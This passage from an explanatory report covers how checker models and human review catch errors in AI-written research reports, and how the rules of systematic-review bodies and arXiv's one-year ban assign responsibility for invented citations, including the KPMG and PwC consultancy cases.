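Checkers help people decide what to read first. In another invented example, 20 of the 200 claims are wrong, and the checker flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 162 | 166 |

Nearly half of the flagged claims are wrong, compared with 2.4% of the others, so the librarian will find most of the errors by reading just 34 claims.

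Suppose instead that the checker shares the writing model's weaknesses and flags only ten of the wrong claims. It flags 28 claims in total, and 10 of the 172 unflagged claims (5.8%) are wrong. The librarian can't tell from the shorter list whether the report has fewer errors or the checker missed more of them.

Reviewers can estimate how many errors a report contains by also sampling the claims that the first checker passed. Suppose the checker flags 34 of a report's 200 claims. A librarian reads all 34 and finds 16 errors, then finds one more in a random sample of 40 from the other 166. At that rate, the 166 unflagged claims contain about four errors, so the estimated total is 20, or 10% of the report's claims. The estimate is rough, because one error in a sample of 40 is compatible with anything from one to about 21 errors among the 166.

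Topaz recommends automated reference checks before peer review. Even if a checker passes a decisive claim, a person should still read its source.

### The case for less human review

Human review is slow and unreliable, and people who insist on it often compare AI with an ideal reviewer who doesn't exist. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, 11% of the entries from the human-only method were wrong. Topaz missed an invented reference even though he was looking for one. Ordinary readers rarely open sources. If a tool makes no more serious errors than people do, requiring a person to repeat its work adds cost and may not improve accuracy.

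AI assistance that saves 41 minutes per study would save about 27 hours in a review of 40 studies. A librarian could spend those hours searching another database or obtaining papers that the agent could not open, which might improve the answer more than rechecking every publication date.

Some tests support giving an AI tool one of the human reviewers' jobs. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) tested Elicit and ChatGPT as replacements for one of two human extractors. Across 30 articles, Elicit's precision and recall were both 92%, and ChatGPT's were 91% and 89%. In its developers' tests, otto-SR extracted values more accurately than graduate-level researchers.

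This is a good argument against having people repeat every step, but it does not yet justify removing them. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, a person verified the AI's work, so the result supports replacing the person who first extracts the data, but not the person who checks it. Helms Andersen and colleagues likewise proposed keeping one of the two people. Results for Elicit also vary. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues found that half of Elicit's extractions only partly matched a human reviewer's or deviated from them, and that another 29% contained more information than the reviewer's. They suggest that a person may need to double-check Elicit's output.

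*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* argues for deciding the level of automation task by task. Before a hospital stopped checking one field, such as the number of patients in each study, it would need to test that field with the current model and the kind of papers it normally uses. The test should compare people alone, the AI with a human check, and the AI alone. The AI-only results are needed to measure what the human check adds.

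The reference answers have to cover entries on which all the methods agree. The protocol for Claude Sonnet 4.6 will assess accuracy only where its two teams disagree. This saves work, but any error that both teams make, including one shared by a person and a model, will count as correct.

The hospital should also decide in advance how many extra major errors it would accept. If the AI alone and the AI with a human check both make major errors in 2.6% of entries, the hospital would need about 3,100 independent entries in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of more than one percentage point. It would need more if errors cluster within papers. A test on 30 articles with one entry each would be far too small.

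If the AI alone passes the test, people could check a random sample of entries in that field instead of every entry. They would need to repeat the full test when the provider changes the model or the hospital starts using a different kind of paper. Passing on patient numbers would not justify dropping the human check on risk of bias, where models do much worse, or on a decisive claim, where one error can change the decision.

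## Who is responsible, and what do current rules require?

A hospital that stops checking part of an agent's work still has to decide who is responsible for the mistakes. The organisations that publish systematic reviews and arXiv, the largest preprint server, all hold authors responsible, whatever software they used. Their rules are much less clear about how much an author has to check.

### The joint position on AI in systematic reviews

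In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish systematic reviews, issued a joint position on AI. The *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) holds review authors accountable for the content, methods and findings of their review, including the decision to use AI. They must justify that decision by showing that the tool is sound, suits the review and will not make the conclusions less reliable. A person must also oversee the AI.

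Authors must declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", for example by deciding which studies are eligible, extracting data, rating the risk of bias or drafting text on the overall strength of the evidence. They usually don't need to declare help with spelling, grammar or structure. The declaration gives the tool's name, version and date of use, what it did, why the authors thought it suitable, its limitations and any interest they have in it. If the hospital manager's report were a Cochrane review, the manager would have to declare nearly everything the agent did.

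Flemyng and colleagues acknowledge that people working alone make mistakes. They cite a trial in which a single person screening abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies, and suggest that AI could reduce this risk by acting as a second reviewer.

#### RAISE, the guidance underneath

The joint position supports RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations for people who write reviews, publish them or build tools for them. Nine of the position's 13 authors disclose that they also wrote RAISE, so this support is not independent.

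According to Thomas and Hair's talk, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, the RAISE team posted one paper in September 2024 and a second version, made up of three papers, in summer 2025. It has since updated the set twice and submitted it to a journal. The National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026) lists the talk in a session on 23 April 2026 for a committee that is revising US standards for systematic reviews. The newest edition of RAISE seems to date from April 2026. The joint position drew on a September 2025 draft of version 2.1 but recommends always using the latest version.

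Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* goes through the April 2026 edition of RAISE stage by stage. The company, which sells review software, warns that the summary is only its own interpretation, so it can help readers follow RAISE but doesn't replace it.

| Stage | What RAISE allows, on this reading |
|---|---|
| Search | AI for early scoping, or as a supplement to a traditional search |
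| Screening | AI, if the team tests it within the review |
| Data extraction | AI, if people review the output and the team tests the tool on this kind of material |
| Judging risk of bias | AI as a supplement to human judgement, tested within the review |
| Combining results across studies | Language models are not acceptable |

A deep research agent runs the whole search and combines the findings, the two tasks for which RAISE least supports using AI. The agent's report could help a review team find studies they had missed, but could not replace the review.

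### How exact are the duties?

The joint position does not specify how much checking is required, what error rate is acceptable or what form an agent's search log should take. Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has no consensus on how well a tool should perform.

Suppose two teams use the same agent to extract 500 figures each. One team checks all 500, while the other checks 20 at random and finds no errors, which is still compatible with an error rate of about 14%. Both teams can say that a person oversaw the AI, and the position sets no numerical standard that an editor could cite to make the second team check more.

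RAISE is more precise about the type of check each task needs. For screening, data extraction and quality assessment, a team has to validate the tool by testing whether it works well enough for its particular review. For search queries and drafted text, a person has to verify the output itself. According to Nested Knowledge, a team that has validated a tool may use its results without checking every one. However, RAISE leaves the team to decide what "well enough" means.

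Before using a tool, the team considers its purpose, the data behind it, its test results, the skills it demands and its legal terms. The team then decides whether to proceed, proceed with extra safeguards or stop. Flemyng and Lenkewitz's *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* lists reasons to consider stopping, including a lack of published validation in a relevant context, performance claims that rest only on the developer's own tests and no way to audit the output. The reliance on developers' tests would count against otto-SR.

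The template that authors can copy into a review's protocol has become slightly stricter. In the 2025 version, authors justified the AI's output by explaining how they knew the tool was sound. In the later version that Flemyng and Lenkewitz present, authors also state the degree of human oversight, such as any steps to review or override the output. They still do this by filling in a blank, and the template sets no minimum level of oversight.

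The rules have good reason not to set a universal error limit. Flemyng and colleagues want authors to consider who will use the review and how much error those users can tolerate. A limit that suited publication years would be far too loose for the result of a decisive trial. But the rules could still require each team to state its own limit, and the size of the sample that will test it, before starting. An editor could then check whether the team had met its limit.

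The duties are weakest on searching. Under the position, authors should publish their prompts and the AI's outputs "wherever possible and practical", but they have no specific duty to report the queries an agent wrote, the pages it could not open or why it stopped searching. PRISMA-S covers some of these details for ordinary searches.

### A PRISMA checklist without PRISMA's approval

PRISMA-trAIce, the most detailed list of what to report, has no official standing. Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* as an extension of the PRISMA guidelines for reviews that use AI as a tool. They adapted its items from existing guidelines for reporting AI research, including one for clinical trials. The paper refers to 14 items, but its table lists 17.

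| What authors report | Flemyng and colleagues | Holst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Name, version and date of use | Name, version, developer and how to obtain it |
| Prompts | Published where possible and practical | In full, or described in detail if very long, with settings such as temperature |
| Human checking | Any steps taken to verify the output, where possible and practical | How many people checked, whether they worked independently, what share of the output they checked and how they settled disagreements |
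| Excluded records | No separate requirement for AI | Separate counts for AI and for people |
| Performance | Evidence that the tool is sound and suits the review | Methods and results of any tests within the review |
| Interests in the tool | The authors' own interests and the tool's funding | No item |
| Minimum amount of checking | None | None |

PRISMA-trAIce would let readers tell the two invented teams apart, because each team would have to report the share of figures that people had checked. The separate counts of exclusions would also show how many records each team had rejected on the AI's decision. But the checklist has no item for pages the agent could not open, so a deep research agent would still need its own search log.

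In August 2026, members of the PRISMA Executive, which approves extensions to the guidelines, publicly declined to endorse the checklist. In *PRISMA-trAIce*, Moher, Page and colleagues (2026) object that its developers did not follow the Executive's process, gave little information on how they chose the items and held no formal consensus exercise. They also worry that the name will confuse authors about which checklist to use. Holst and colleagues had openly presented their checklist as a proposal. They argue that a consensus process lasting several years could produce a guideline that is obsolete on publication, and that unreported AI use is the greater risk in the meantime.

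The letter criticises how the checklist came about but does not identify a faulty item. A review team can therefore still find the items useful, as long as it doesn't present them as an official PRISMA standard. Moher and colleagues agree that PRISMA needs guidance on AI tools, and the Executive is developing its own guidance. Another extension, PRISMA-AI, is mainly for reviews that study AI and had not appeared by December 2025, three years after its announcement.

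### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv goes further than the review organisations because it penalises authors directly. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for submissions with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a language model's output. His examples, which 404 Media quotes, include invented references and remarks that the model left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary. Moderators have to verify the evidence before arXiv imposes a ban, and authors can appeal, TechSpot reports.

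Dietterich's announcement makes authors responsible for a wide range of faults, including plagiarism, bias and misleading content. The ban applies to far fewer cases because it requires proof that nobody checked. The more common fault in agents' reports is a real reference that doesn't support its claim. That would rarely provide the proof, since a careful author could also have misread the source.

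arXiv also now describes the penalty in less rigid terms. In May, Dietterich said that after a ban, authors would need a reputable peer-reviewed venue to accept a paper before they could submit it to arXiv. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requirement would apply in "a number of cases" and typically end after three such papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to the submission. For a scientific collaboration with thousands of members, arXiv would leave the main sanction to the collaboration.

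Researchers disagree about whether the ban can work. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes it as a measure against paper mills, in a field with many rules but few ways to enforce them. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University says that thousands of arXiv papers a year may contain invented references, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer any appeal. If staff pursue only a few cases, authors will have little reason to fear the ban. Regular figures on bans and appeals would help show which of them is right.

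The number of submissions makes enforcement harder. arXiv received a record 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. The Insider reports that on 1 October arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, but that a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it. Four co-authors could therefore submit eight papers a month. arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the limit, so the increase alone doesn't show that the limit failed.

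### What journals and conferences do

Peer review does not reliably catch invented references. GPTZero reported finding more than 100 invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a top academic AI conference (Goldman, 2026). GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text, so it benefits from such findings, but others can check the references.

Some journals act after publication. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes several retractions involving Korean researchers. *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper on detecting fake news for odd wording and many irrelevant or incorrect references. Researchers at a state institute withdrew their own paper after learning that AI had made up 11 references. A government-funded study of China's space industry had errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references and cited a policy document on eye health. The journal article was retracted, and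 its author received a three-year ban on journal publications.

According to Retraction Watch, journals have retracted 205 papers from Korean institutions since 2023 over AI-generated material and 316 over problems with citations or sources. Some journals do respond, then, but these counts don't measure the share of faulty papers they deal with. In the Lancet audit, that share was under 2%. Even a prompt retraction can come too late if an agent has already read and cited the paper.

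### Two cases from consultancies

A consultancy can publish a report without a journal editor, and the joint position applies only to authors who publish with its four organisations. Two cases from 2026 show what can happen without such rules.

| | KPMG | PwC Middle East |
|---|---|---|
| What it published | A report on AI agents and customer experience, October 2025 | Four "thought leadership" reports, 2024 to 2026 |
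| What failed | Only five of 45 citations were accurate, and four organisations disputed claims about their use of AI | False footnotes, invented citations and claims that could not be verified |
| Who found it | GPTZero, and the *Financial Times* then verified the errors | GPTZero |
| What was corrected | KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation | No correction reported |
| Was AI use confirmed? | No, only inferred | No, only inferred |

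GPTZero published its findings on KPMG's AI report on 12 June 2026. UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London called the report's claims about them untrue or misleading, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. These organisations know how they use AI, so their objections are much stronger evidence than another article repeating GPTZero's findings. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* reports that the *Financial Times* also verified the errors.

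However, the count of faulty citations comes from GPTZero alone, and some later accounts made it sound worse. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reports that 40 of the 45 citation titles were fake. GPTZero's breakdown, which Going Concern quotes, lists five accurate citations, 28 that reworded a real source's title or attached false details to it, and 12 that were too vague or flawed to judge. At least 33 of the 45 therefore referred to real sources.

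The claim about AI use also became firmer as it spread. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) records that the pattern of errors suggested an unverified AI research tool, but that the system and the extent of its involvement "remain unconfirmed". OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, presents AI generation as a fact, and the entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated.

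The evidence on PwC is weaker. It comes from the OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026), another AI-generated summary, which does not represent the OECD's official views. The summary relies on findings by GPTZero, a company with an interest in the subject, so they are best treated as allegations until PwC or an independent investigator confirms them.

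Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, warns that such reports cause "secondary hallucinations", because people and AI systems trust large consultancies and repeat their errors. An agent that read the KPMG report before its withdrawal could have cited it accurately and still misinformed the reader about UBS. KPMG would be responsible for that claim, and for correcting it, whether a language model had generated it or an employee had made it up.

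### Authors, developers or publishers?

Authors choose the tool, see its output first and know which claims their conclusion depends on. If they could pass responsibility to a software company or an editor, they would have less reason to check. Dietterich also argues that if authors clearly didn't check a model's output, readers can't trust anything else in the paper. But authors can't inspect some of what a commercial tool does, such as the search query Elicit sends.

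Developers can prevent some errors that thousands of authors would otherwise each have to catch. Tay reports that academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Tay's test covered only 100 references, and even finding no invented ones in a sample that size would be compatible with an invention rate of about 3%. These tools can also cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, so authors still have to read the source.

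Flemyng and colleagues call on developers to explain publicly how their tools work, publish full test results and disclose known limitations and biases. They don't propose a penalty for developers who refuse. Review teams can decline to use those developers' tools, but this may make little difference to a company with many other customers.

Publishers can check a paper once on behalf of all its later readers, and only they can correct or retract the published version. Richardson points out that this role fits arXiv poorly, because its mission is to share research quickly, without formal peer review. Sigurðsson adds that tools for detecting AI text take a lot of work to test and install, and soon go out of date as models improve and authors adapt. Checking whether a reference exists should remain useful for longer, because it depends on a good catalogue rather than on how a model writes.

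The work could be divided according to what each party can do well. Developers would make their tools log every search and reject citations that don't lead to a source, publishers would check that references exist, and authors would judge whether the sources support the conclusion. Current penalties fall almost entirely on authors. An arXiv author can be banned for a year over one invented reference, while the company whose model generated it faces no penalty under arXiv's rules or the joint position.

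Neither set of rules applies to the hospital manager, because the report is for internal use. The hospital therefore has to decide how much checking to require and who must approve the report before anyone spends money on reminders.
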